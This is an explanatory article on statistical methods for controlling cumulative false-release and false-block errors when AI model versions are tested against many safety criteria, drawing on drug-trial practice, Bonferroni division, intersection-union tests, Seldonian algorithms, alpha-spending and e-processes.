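# Controlling cumulative error when AI models are tested against many safety criteria, version after version

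## How safety tests err, and how the errors add up

Developers of AI models test a new version for safety before they release it, but each test uses only a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts (requests to the model), while users will send an endless variety. Sometimes an unsafe version happens to answer every test prompt harmlessly, or a safe one fails because the test includes the few prompts it handles badly. For a single test, a developer can hold the chance of releasing an unsafe version to one in twenty or less. But developers check each version against many criteria and release version after version, and over enough tests at least one wrong decision becomes nearly certain. Statisticians call this the multiplicity problem and have studied it for decades, largely for drug trials and genetics. Some of their methods limit the total chance of error and divide it among the tests,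 while others limit the share of decisions that are wrong.

The *candidate* is the new version under consideration, and the *incumbent* is the version now in use. If the candidate fails, the incumbent stays in use. A *criterion* is one safety requirement with a measurable limit.

### One criterion, two errors

Suppose the criterion is that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests for help with fraud. The developer runs the candidate on a random sample of such requests and counts the harmful answers. The true harm rate, over all such requests the model could receive, remains unknown. If it is 1% or more and the candidate passes, the developer has made a *false release*. If it is below 1% and the candidate fails, the developer has made a *false block*, and users keep the incumbent unnecessarily.

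A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a provisional assumption that the data may refute. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the null hypothesis that a language model's failure rate is at or above the limit. A developer who adopts it treats every candidate as unsafe until the data rule that out. A false release is then a type I error (rejecting a null hypothesis that is true), and a false block is a type II error (failing to reject one that is false).

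Drug trials usually start from the opposite assumption, that the drug does nothing. The US drug regulator's guidance on trials with several outcomes, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), warns that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, because the trial may have been too small. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that a conventional significance test can provide evidence only against the null hypothesis.

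A release decision depends heavily on whether the test starts by assuming that the candidate is safe or unsafe. Suppose the developer assumes it is safe and blocks it only on significant evidence of harm, at the usual 5% threshold. With 50 prompts, it takes three harmful answers to reach that threshold, and a candidate with a true harm rate of 3%, three times the limit, is released 81% of the time. With 10 prompts, it is released 97% of the time, so testing less makes release easier. If the developer instead assumes the candidate is unsafe, neither 10 nor 50 prompts are enough to release it, because an unsafe candidate is too likely to give no harmful answers in so few prompts. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) call the first rule "no detected harm" in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In their example, a candidate's score has dropped by 0.20 against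 a tolerance of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.10. The rule releases this candidate with probability 56%, whereas a test that starts by assuming the candidate is unsafe releases it with probability 0.08%.

European food regulation already places the burden of proof on those claiming safety. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a reflection paper on the European Food Safety Authority, contrasts medicine with food safety, where the applicant has to reject the hypothesis that there is an effect. The authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* applies the same principle to field studies of pesticides. If simpler tests have not ruled out a risk, the analysis starts by assuming that the product causes harm.

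### Level, p-value, confidence bound and power

Suppose the developer runs 299 prompts and passes the candidate only if every answer is harmless. If the true harm rate is exactly 1%, the probability that all 299 answers are harmless is 0.99^299, or 4.95%. The probability is lower at higher harm rates; for example, it is 0.24% at a rate of 2%. So an unsafe candidate, with a harm rate of 1% or more, passes at most 5% of the time. That 5% is the *level* of the test, the highest probability of a false release that its design allows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 prompts for a 1% limit, rising to 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

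The *p-value* of a test result is the probability of getting a result at least as favourable if the candidate were exactly at the limit. The candidate passes when the p-value is no larger than the level. With 299 prompts, the p-value is 0.0495 if no answer is harmful and 0.20 if one is, so a single harmful answer makes the candidate fail. A developer who wants to allow one harmful answer needs 473 prompts. The p-value is not the probability that the candidate is unsafe, which also depends on how often the developer's training produces unsafe candidates.

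A *confidence bound* runs the calculation in reverse, from the result to the harm rates that it makes implausible. For no harmful answers in 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, Kaur gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. If the true rate were any higher, a test of that size would find no harmful answers less than 5% of the time. A candidate passes at level 5% exactly when its 95% upper bound is no higher than the limit, so the two methods give the same decision, but the bound also shows how far below the limit the candidate is likely to be. A small test gives a high bound even when the result is clean. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of an AI evaluation protocol, reports an upper bound of 13.9% from a clean result on 20 components. That was low enough for the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand but would be far too high for a limit of 1%.

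*Power* is the probability that a truly acceptable candidate passes, and it depends on the candidate's true harm rate. In the 299-prompt test, a candidate with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, but one at 0.5%, which also meets the criterion, passes only 22%. The simplest way to raise power at a fixed level is to use more prompts. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 harmful answers allowed, the level stays below 5% and the 0.5% candidate passes about 79% of the time.

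The limit may also be relative, so that the candidate must not be worse than the incumbent by more than a set tolerance. This is called a *non-inferiority test*. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a consultation draft, covers such tests for both safety and efficacy. A new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the tolerance. The agency warns that a trial that is poor at telling treatments apart makes them look alike, which raises the chance of a false pass. For AI models, the equivalent would be a prompt set so easy that good and bad versions score the same. Comparisons also need more data. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

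All these figures hold only if the prompts are independent and the labels are correct. Test writers often build prompts from templates, and a model tends to respond similarly to variants of the same template. Kaur applies the standard correction from survey statistics: with m prompts per template and a correlation ρ between answers within a template, n prompts are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 299 prompts are equivalent to 88. Labelling errors can distort results as much. If another AI model judges the answers and misses four harmful ones in ten, a candidate at the 1% limit has no harmful answers flagged on 299 prompts 17% of the time instead of 5%. Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set and adjust the pass mark to match, though the uncertainty in those estimates reduces the test's power.

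### Many versions, many criteria

If a developer tests 24 unsafe versions one after another, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the tests stop all 24 with probability 0.95^24, or about 29%. The chance of at least one false release is therefore about 71%. This is the worst case, because a safe version cannot cause a false release. If only six of the 24 are unsafe, the chance is 26%. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates in which any candidate that passed could be released. The search ended in a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, even though each candidate alone had less than a 4% chance of passing.

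The more tests a sound model must pass, the more likely it is to be blocked by mistake. Suppose it faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the developer requires a pass on every test, the probability of a false block is 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. The 5% is the shortfall in each test's power, which is separate from the test's level and in practice is often above 5%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides on product changes using guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen by more than a set margin. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a sound change passes all of them less than 11% of the time.

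False blocks become more likely as criteria are added, and each new version is another chance for a false release. As long as the developer requires a pass on every criterion, adding criteria does not raise the false-release probability for one candidate, because an unsafe candidate must still pass the criterion it violates. If success on any one of several tests is enough, each extra test is another chance to succeed by luck. The FDA calculates that ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, produce at least one false success about 22% of the time.

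### The union bound and Bonferroni division

Test errors are seldom independent, although assuming they are makes the calculations easier. Successive versions share much of their training, and developers reuse prompts. When ten tests each have a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 5% if the errors always coincide, about 40% if they are independent, and 50%, the sum of the individual chances, if no two ever coincide. The average number of errors is 0.5 in all three cases. The 5% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since when errors always coincide, any error means that all ten tests are wrong.

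The sum is a ceiling whatever the dependence. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and dropping the last term can only raise the right-hand side. Adding further events one at a time gives the *union bound*: the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. Nothing in the derivation depends on how the events are related.

*Bonferroni division* keeps the total at or below α over m tests by running each at level α/m, so that the levels add up to α. A developer who allows a total of 5% (the *error budget*) over 24 versions gives each test about 0.21%. The clean-sheet test then needs 615 prompts instead of 299, and the candidate with a 0.1% harm rate passes 54% of the time, down from 74%. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, dividing the level by 100 cut harmful releases from 97.5% of trials to 3.0%.

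The error budget need not be split equally. The FDA gives the example of weighting four outcomes 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, provided the investigators choose the weights in advance. The developer also doesn't need to know the number of tests. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2020) describes an infinite series of shares that sum to one. This is a form of alpha-spending, which means deciding beforehand how much of the budget each successive test may use. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction allows a level of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m) for each test, slightly more than α/m. For 24 versions, the level is 0.2135% instead of 0.2083%, a gain hardly worth the extra assumption. In every variant, each test must hold its level given everything that happened before, and a developer who tunes the next candidate on the last test's prompts violates this condition.

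The union bound also applies to false blocks. Schultzberg and colleagues split the allowed false-block probability among the guardrails. To pass a good change 80% of the time with ten guardrails, each guardrail can have a false-block probability of 2%, so each needs 98% power. The developer needs more test data to reach that power, but the significance level of each test stays the same.

### Three measures of accumulated error

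Let V be the number of false releases in a series of decisions and R the total number of releases. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability that V is at least one. The *expected number of false releases* is the average of V over many imagined repetitions of the series. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average of V/R, the share of released versions that should not have been released, which is set to zero when nothing is released. Tian and Ramdas define the same three quantities for hypothesis tests in general.

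In an invented example, a developer tests ten candidates, four unsafe and six safe, with independent tests that pass an unsafe candidate 5% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time. The expected number of false releases is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The FWER is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. The FDR is about 3.5%. Exactly one false release happens 17.1% of the time and then makes up 17.9% of the releases on average, which contributes 3.1 percentage points. Cases with two or more false releases add the other 0.4. The second column repeats the calculation for a developer whose training goes worse.

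| Measure | 4 unsafe, 6 safe | 9 unsafe, 1 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false releases | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| FWER | 18.5% | 37% |
| FDR | 3.5% | 23% |

The FWER cannot exceed the expected number of false releases, because every series with a false release adds at least one to the count. The FDR cannot exceed the FWER, because the share of releases that are false is at most one, and is zero when there is no false release. Bonferroni division caps the expected number of false releases, so it also caps the FWER and the FDR.

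The FDR changes most between the columns, although the tests are identical. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* gives a factory example of the same effect, in which a test flags 5% of good batches and 80% of bad ones. When 980 of 1,000 batches are good, 49 of the 65 flagged batches are good; when 500 are good, only 25 of the 425 flagged are. The level of a test therefore doesn't determine what share of the released versions is unsafe. A cap on the FDR still lets the number of unsafe releases grow with the number of good ones. With a 5% cap, a developer with 100 releases may have put out five unsafe versions on average and still be within the limit.

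## A model upgrade judged on 32 criteria at once

An upgrade can raise a model's average score and still make it worse in one language or at one kind of task. Zhang and colleagues study how a developer can guard against this by comparing the new model with the current one on a fixed list of criteria, 32 in their largest simulation. The new model counts as harmful if its average score on any criterion drops by more than a set tolerance, however much it improves on the others.

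### Three release rules

Let D be the candidate's true average score on one criterion minus the incumbent's, and let ε be the tolerance. The candidate meets the criterion if D ≥ −ε. The developer knows only an estimate D̂, with standard error σ, and can act on it in three ways. The table applies each to the example from the previous section, where D = −0.20, ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.10. At the 5% level, z = 1.645.

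| Rule | Release if | Lowest estimate that passes | Chance of releasing this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | −0.050 | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | −0.214 | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | +0.114 | 0.083% |

The point-estimate rule ignores the uncertainty, "no detected harm" counts it in the candidate's favour, and non-inferiority counts it against the candidate. If the developer tests a quarter as many examples, σ doubles and the chance of a false release rises to 23% under the point-estimate rule, 81% under "no detected harm" and 0.83% under non-inferiority. With less and less data, these chances approach 50%, 95% and 5%. Only non-inferiority lets the developer choose the maximum chance of a false release.

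Some recent release procedures nevertheless rely on point estimates. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small language model that trains on problems it proposes itself. A new version's improvement must be statistically significant at the 5% level. For skills learned earlier, the only requirement is that measured accuracy on each old test set must not drop by more than 0.05, so the procedure requires stronger evidence of progress than of retention. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets fixed thresholds on five measures for applications built on language models, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%. With 200 tests, an application whose true pass rate is 94% still meets that threshold about a third of the time.

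### Testing every criterion at the full level

Suppose the developer releases a candidate only if it passes a non-inferiority test on all K criteria. Bonferroni division would run each test at level α/K, but here the developer can run every test at the full α. As the previous section noted, a harmful candidate must still pass the test for any criterion that it violates. For any one such criterion, therefore,

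P(release) ≤ P(passing the test for the violated criterion) ≤ α.

The proof holds for any number of criteria, however their results are related. In terms of p-values, the developer releases the candidate if the largest of the K p-values is at most α.

Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is harmful, meaning that it violates at least one criterion. This hypothesis is a union of K possible violations, and rejecting it requires a pass on all K criteria, which is the intersection. In a *union-intersection test*, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect on any outcome. A single success is enough to reject it, so the significance level does need to be divided among the tests.

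The FDA gives examples of both. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, so each test uses the full significance level. For a burn treatment, either faster wound closure or less scarring could be enough, so the two tests have to share the error allowance.

Requiring a pass on every test, each run at the full level, can be stricter than the nominal level. In *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) consider a drug that has no effect on either of two independent outcomes. At a level of 2.5% per test, it passes both with probability 0.025², or 0.0625%. They calculate that each test could run at about 15.8%, the square root of 0.025, and the drug would still pass both only 2.5% of the time. But at that level, a drug that clearly works on one outcome and has no effect on the other would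 pass both about 15.8% of the time. The FDA calls raising the level in this way "not acceptable", and a model developer has good reason to agree, because an upgrade that improves most things and damages one is a common worry.

The proof also assumes a single release decision. Niehaus and colleagues point out that a regulator can approve a drug for women without evidence that it works in men. Similarly, a developer might release a candidate in some languages and keep the incumbent in others. Each language would then involve a separate release decision, and the chances of a false release would add up again.

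### The simulation

In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the candidate scores either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the incumbent on each test example, and the tolerance is an average drop of 0.02. A candidate exactly at the tolerance beats the incumbent on 45% of examples. The harmful candidate beats it on 44.5% of examples for one criterion, which is just beyond the tolerance, and on 70% for every other criterion. The simulation used 512 examples per criterion and 20,000 trials. The second column of the table, calculated from this design, shows how many examples the candidate must beat the incumbent on for every criterion when there are 32 criteria.

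| Rule | Wins needed out of 512 | Harmful releases, 1 criterion | Harmful releases, 32 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm, 5% divided by number of criteria | 197 | 92.74% | 99.73% |
| Point estimate | 231 | 41.16% | 40.87% |
| Non-inferiority, 5% for each criterion | 250 | 2.89% | 2.61% |
| Non-inferiority, 5% divided by number of criteria | 265 | 2.89% | 0.05% |

The same Bonferroni division makes the non-inferiority test stricter and the "no detected harm" test more lenient. In a search for harm, a significant result blocks the candidate. Dividing the significance level requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so fewer candidates fail. With one criterion, the candidate needs 212 wins to avoid an alarm; with 32, it needs only 197 on each. Without the division, an acceptable candidate exactly at the tolerance on 32 independent criteria would set off at least one false alarm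 about 81% of the time. A developer who adopts the division as a safety measure therefore gets fewer false blocks but more false releases.

### What 32 criteria cost in test data

The full-level test controls false releases, but it can block most acceptable candidates. The researchers also simulated a candidate slightly better than the incumbent on every criterion, with D = 0.01. On 512 examples per criterion, the candidate passed 96% of the time with one criterion, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. When they also divided the level among the criteria, it passed 16% of the time with eight and never with 32.

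Low power also raises the share of released candidates that are harmful. Suppose half of a developer's candidates are like the harmful one in the simulation and half are like the acceptable one. With 32 criteria and 512 examples per criterion, about 10% of the released candidates would be harmful. With 2,048 examples per criterion, the acceptable candidate passes almost every time, and the share falls to about 1.5%.

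By the usual normal approximation, a developer testing one criterion needs about 275 examples for an 80% chance of passing this acceptable candidate. With 32 independent criteria, the developer needs about 760 examples per criterion, or about 1,320 if they needlessly divide the significance level by 32. The number per criterion grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of criteria, though the total also grows with each criterion added. The margin matters more, since a candidate only half as far inside the tolerance requires four times as many examples.

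Two features of the test set can reduce the cost. The first is overlap between criteria. When the simulated results on all 32 criteria shared the same random variation, the acceptable candidate passed 96% of the time instead of 24%, because its lucky and unlucky draws coincided. The harmful candidate still passed less than 3% of the time. The second is pairing, which means running both models on the same examples. The variance of the difference between two scores is

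Var(candidate) + Var(incumbent) − 2 Cov(candidate, incumbent),

so the more the two models find the same examples hard, the more precise the comparison. In an artificial case with very similar models, pairing reduced the variance about 200-fold.

### Searching among candidates

The guarantee covers one candidate, which the developer must choose before seeing the test results. Developers often have several candidates, such as copies saved at different stages of training. If the developer can release any candidate that passes, one lucky pass is enough, and the search becomes an at-least-one test. That is why the previous section's search through 100 harmful candidates needed Bonferroni division. The developer divides by the number of candidates but not by the number of criteria, because each candidate still has to pass every criterion.

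Zhang and colleagues give two alternatives that run each test at the full level α. One is to fix the order of the candidates in advance, test them in turn and stop at the first failure. The developer can then choose among those that passed. A harmful candidate can be released only if the first harmful one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most α. But a weak candidate near the front ends the search before better ones are tested. The other alternative is to search freely on separate development data, then test only the chosen candidate on fresh data.

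They tried the second method on a made-up upgrade with eight criteria. The upgrade would raise the average score by 0.115 but reduce one criterion by 0.06, six times its tolerance. The developer could blend the upgrade's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with the incumbent's instead of releasing it whole. Within the tolerance, blending the whole model in one proportion could raise the average by at most about 0.019, while blending two parts in different proportions could raise it by about 0.067. After a search through 441 blends and one final test on 2,048 examples per criterion, the average gain was 0.013 with one proportion and 0.048 with two. With 128 examples per criterion, the gain with two proportions was only 0.010. None of the 4,000 trials in any setting released a harmful blend. The researchers designed the example so that separate blending would help, so it is weak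 evidence of how often real models would benefit.

If the chosen candidate fails, a repaired version needs new test data or a sequential testing plan fixed beforehand, because the developer has already learned from the results. A developer who tests successive models on the same test set has this problem over a longer period.

### The digits experiments

The researchers also ran the procedure on real networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from a public set of 1,797 images. Each digit was a criterion, with a tolerance of three percentage points. In the first experiment, they continued training on the digits 0 to 4 only, and average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0% as the network forgot the rest. Blending the old and new weights restored accuracy to about 94.9%. In the second experiment, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9%, and the blends scored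 slightly lower. Each experiment had five runs, and in all ten runs the blend they had chosen for release failed the test, so the incumbent stayed.

The cause was a shortage of data. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images, and the test used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a lower confidence bound of

D̂ − W √(ln(1/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of images and W is the width of the range of possible differences. Here W is 2, because on any image the candidate can do better than the incumbent by one point or worse by one point. With 36 images, the subtracted term is 0.41. The candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by 38 percentage points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent already gets more than 90% right. To bring the term below 0.03 would take about 6,658 images per digit, or 37 times the whole data set.

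Much of that requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores in the range and so allows for two models that disagree on every image, although similar models disagree on few. Suppose the developer instead releases the candidate only if it makes no new mistakes, meaning it gets right every image that the incumbent got right. A candidate at least three points worse would make new mistakes on at least 3% of images, so the chance of seeing none in 99 images is at most 0.97^99, or 4.9%. So 99 images per digit would be enough for a valid test, although a single new mistake would block the candidate. The experiment had 360 test images in total, which is too few even for this test. The study has no results for large language models, so we don't know how many examples a realistic upgrade would need.

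### Spotify's rule for product changes

Schultzberg and colleagues combine both kinds of test in one rule. Spotify releases a change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast minutes played as a guardrail. Across M tests, the two kinds need opposite corrections to keep the total chance of a false release within α and of a false block within β.

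| | At-least-one rule (union-intersection) | All-or-none rule (intersection-union) |
|---|---|---|
| Release if | any test succeeds | every test succeeds |
| Level of each test | α/M | α |
| False-block allowance of each test | β | β/M |

Spotify's combined rule therefore tests S success metrics at α/S each and G guardrails at the full α. It sets the power of every test at 1 − β/(G + 1), because a release requires all G guardrails and at least one success metric to pass. With five guardrails and β = 20%, each test needs 96.7% power, which takes about twice as many users as 80% power.

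The researchers simulated a beneficial change with five success metrics, five guardrails and a few other checks, all independent. Without any correction, the change passed 26% of the time. Dividing only the significance levels raised this to 32%, and correcting the power as well raised it to 86%. When the success and guardrail metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the corrected rule passed the change 95% of the time, well above the 80% target, so the experiment used more data than necessary. The FDA recommends the same remedy for two outcomes. If they are independent and each has 80% power, the chance of detecting both effects is only 64%, so it suggests about 90% power for each. It also advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two outcomes, so requiring it on 32 is likely to be very demanding.

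Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric significantly worsens or if a check on the experiment itself fails. These extra tests can only block changes, so the limit on false releases still holds for the guardrails. But some metrics are tested only for significant worsening. In Spotify's example, one of these is the share of users whose app crashes, so a change passes on that metric if no harm is detected. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no evidence of safety, but they accept it for convenience, since a non-inferiority test would require staff to set a margin for every metric. They also report that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when it needs a large sample. An AI developer testing for a rare but serious harm would also need a large sample, and so would be tempted to use the weaker test on a criterion that especially needs the stronger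 one.

### Seldonian algorithms

Some criteria matter more than others, and a developer may want a lower chance of error on those. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user set a separate error level for each constraint on a machine-learning system. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. If gᵢ measures the i-th kind of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero unacceptable, the algorithm has to satisfy

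P(gᵢ(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

A user could set δᵢ at 1% for dangerous advice and 10% for a lesser fault. The UMass tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* shows one way to meet these conditions. The algorithm splits the data in two, uses one part to choose a candidate, and uses the other to compute an upper confidence bound on each gᵢ. It returns the candidate if every bound is at or below zero, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

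This algorithm tests one candidate, which has to pass on every constraint, so the intersection-union argument applies. If the confidence bounds are valid, the probability of returning a model that violates any constraint is at most the largest δᵢ. Taken separately, the conditions would allow a probability as high as the sum of the δᵢ.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, requiring that a new dosing policy not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this requirement, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policies in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

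Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to three language models of up to about three billion parameters, with a single constraint on the average harmfulness of the answers. A separate model, trained on human judgements, scores the harmfulness. The guarantee applies to those scores, so it does not cover harm that the scoring model fails to recognise. If a newly trained model fails the test, the developer can go back to the base model.

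## Repeated looks at one candidate: alpha-spending from drug trials to AI testing

So far, the developer has fixed the number of prompts in advance and looked at the results once. In practice, results often arrive gradually, and people check them along the way. Medical researchers faced the same situation in drug trials that last for years. If a drug clearly works halfway through, it is hard to justify giving other patients a placebo until the end. But if the researchers test the data repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, a useless drug has several chances to succeed by luck.

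Testing a drug with no effect at the usual 5% level produces a false positive about 14% of the time with five equally spaced looks at the data, and about 25% of the time with 20. Five independent tests would give 23%, but each look reuses data from earlier ones, so the errors overlap. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method*, a guide to trial software, traces the problem to a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe. Repeated checking is common outside medicine too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, of whom 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

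### Stricter thresholds at each look

In 1977, Pocock proposed a stricter threshold that stays the same at every look. Two years later, O'Brien and Fleming proposed one that starts extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. Both apply to Z, the observed effect divided by its standard error. In a single test at the 5% level, Z must exceed 1.96 in either direction. For five looks, *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives Pocock's threshold as 2.41 and O'Brien and Fleming's at look k as 2.04 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 to 2.04. The last two columns of the table convert these thresholds to levels.

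| Look | Data collected | False positives so far, testing at 5% every time | Pocock level | O'Brien-Fleming level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The Pocock levels add up to about 8% and the O'Brien-Fleming levels to about 7%, yet each method keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%, again because the looks share data. Bonferroni division would allow only 1% per look. Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early. O'Brien and Fleming's makes the final test almost as easy to pass as a single test, so the trial needs few extra patients.

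A trial of the heart drug propranolol in 3,837 patients used the O'Brien-Fleming method, with seven planned looks at the data. At the sixth, the test statistic Z was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the monitoring board stopped the trial almost a year early. But the board had scheduled its meetings by date, whereas the method assumed equal amounts of new data between looks, and nobody knew what the thresholds should be if the board called an extra meeting.

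Lan and DeMets solved this with a *spending function*, α(t), which fixes how much of the total error the trial may have used once it has collected a fraction t of its planned data. At each look, the statistician calculates the threshold that brings the cumulative chance of a false positive up to α(t). A function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's method is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the total is 5%. After each fifth of the data, the cumulative error is 0.001%, 0.19%, 1.1%, 2.8% and 5%. If a look planned for the halfway point happens at 53%, the allowance simply rises from 0.56% to 0.71%.

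*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of clot removal for stroke in which the alpha-spending function required a one-sided p-value below 0.0125 at the first look. The p-value was 0.004, and the investigators stopped recruiting after 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed follow-up.

### Adding prompts until the candidate passes

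An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by adding prompts until the candidate passes. In the earlier test for a harm rate below 1%, a candidate could pass with no harmful answers in 299 prompts, one in 473, two in 628, three in 773 or four in 913. Each of these tests is valid at the 5% level if the developer chooses it beforehand. But if the evaluator starts with 299 prompts and adds prompts to reach the next size after each failure, a candidate whose true harm rate is exactly 1% has an 11.8% chance of passing. If the evaluator instead discards each failed run and draws 299 fresh prompts, that candidate has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts.

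Spending functions can limit this error too. *Group-sequential analysis may allow for early trial termination* applies one to a medical measurement method, under the null hypothesis that the method's error is at or above a benchmark. The equivalent null hypothesis in AI testing is that the candidate is unsafe. Under either hypothesis, only early passes use up the error budget. Ciolino and colleagues point out that stopping a trial because it looks futile does not raise the chance of a false positive. Likewise, an evaluator can block a candidate at any look without raising the chance of a false release, although false blocks become more likely.

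Two conditions make spending functions awkward for AI testing. The evaluator needs a planned total, because no error allowance remains once t reaches 1. The timing of the looks also must not depend on the results, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states. An evaluator who sees a near miss and quickly adds 50 prompts violates this second condition. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that deliberate abuse of the timing can double the error rate, though the common spending functions are much less vulnerable.

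### Betting against the "unsafe" hypothesis

An *e-process* removes both conditions. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets, before each prompt, that the answer will be harmless, at odds that are fair if the candidate's harm rate is exactly 1%. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average, so a large gain is evidence that the rate is below 1%. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. An e-process keeps this property no matter when the evaluator decides to stop.

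Let M be the gambler's money, and let x be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. After each prompt,

new M = M × (1 + λ(0.01 − x)),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the answer is known. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use an update of this form to test robots when real trials are expensive. With λ = 10/11, a harmless answer multiplies M by 1.0091 and a harmful one by 0.1. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

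The candidate passes as soon as M reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that an unsafe candidate ever reaches this threshold is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the gambler would finish with more, on average, than the one unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair or unfavourable game. The bound holds no matter when the evaluator stops, so they may check M after each prompt and continue for as long as the testing budget lasts.

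Suppose the first 100 answers are harmless, which raises M to 2.47, and the next is harmful, which lowers it to 0.25. If all later answers are harmless, M is 1.5 after 300 prompts and exceeds 20 at prompt 587, when the candidate passes. Without the harmful answer, the candidate would have passed at prompt 332. The table compares this test with a single planned look and with Bonferroni division over five planned looks.

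| Harmful answers | Prompts needed, one planned look | Five planned looks at 1% each | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 459 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 662 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 838 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,001 | 1,098 |
| 4 | 913 | 1,157 | 1,353 |

The e-process does well when the candidate is very safe, because this bet is the best one for a harm rate of 0.1%. A candidate at that rate always passes eventually, after about 445 prompts on average. But a candidate at 0.5%, which also meets the criterion, passes only about half the time, however long the evaluator continues, because its occasional harmful answers cost the gambler too much. To remedy this, the evaluator can divide the starting money among several bets, as Ramdas and colleagues describe. If half goes on a bet designed for 0.5%, both candidates pass eventually, and a clean run takes 387 prompts instead of 332. A poor bet can cause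 false blocks, but it cannot raise the chance of a false release above 5%.

Several recent evaluation methods for AI use this approach. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a system's risk is above the limit and passes the system when the evidence against that hypothesis reaches the threshold. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, apply an e-process to teams of AI agents and measure an error rate of at most 4.71% at every bet size they allow. They note that the results need not be independent. However, the unsafe hypothesis must hold for each new result, given all the earlier ones. Prompts written from one template can violate this, because after 20 harmless answers, the next is probably harmless too, even if the model is unsafe overall.

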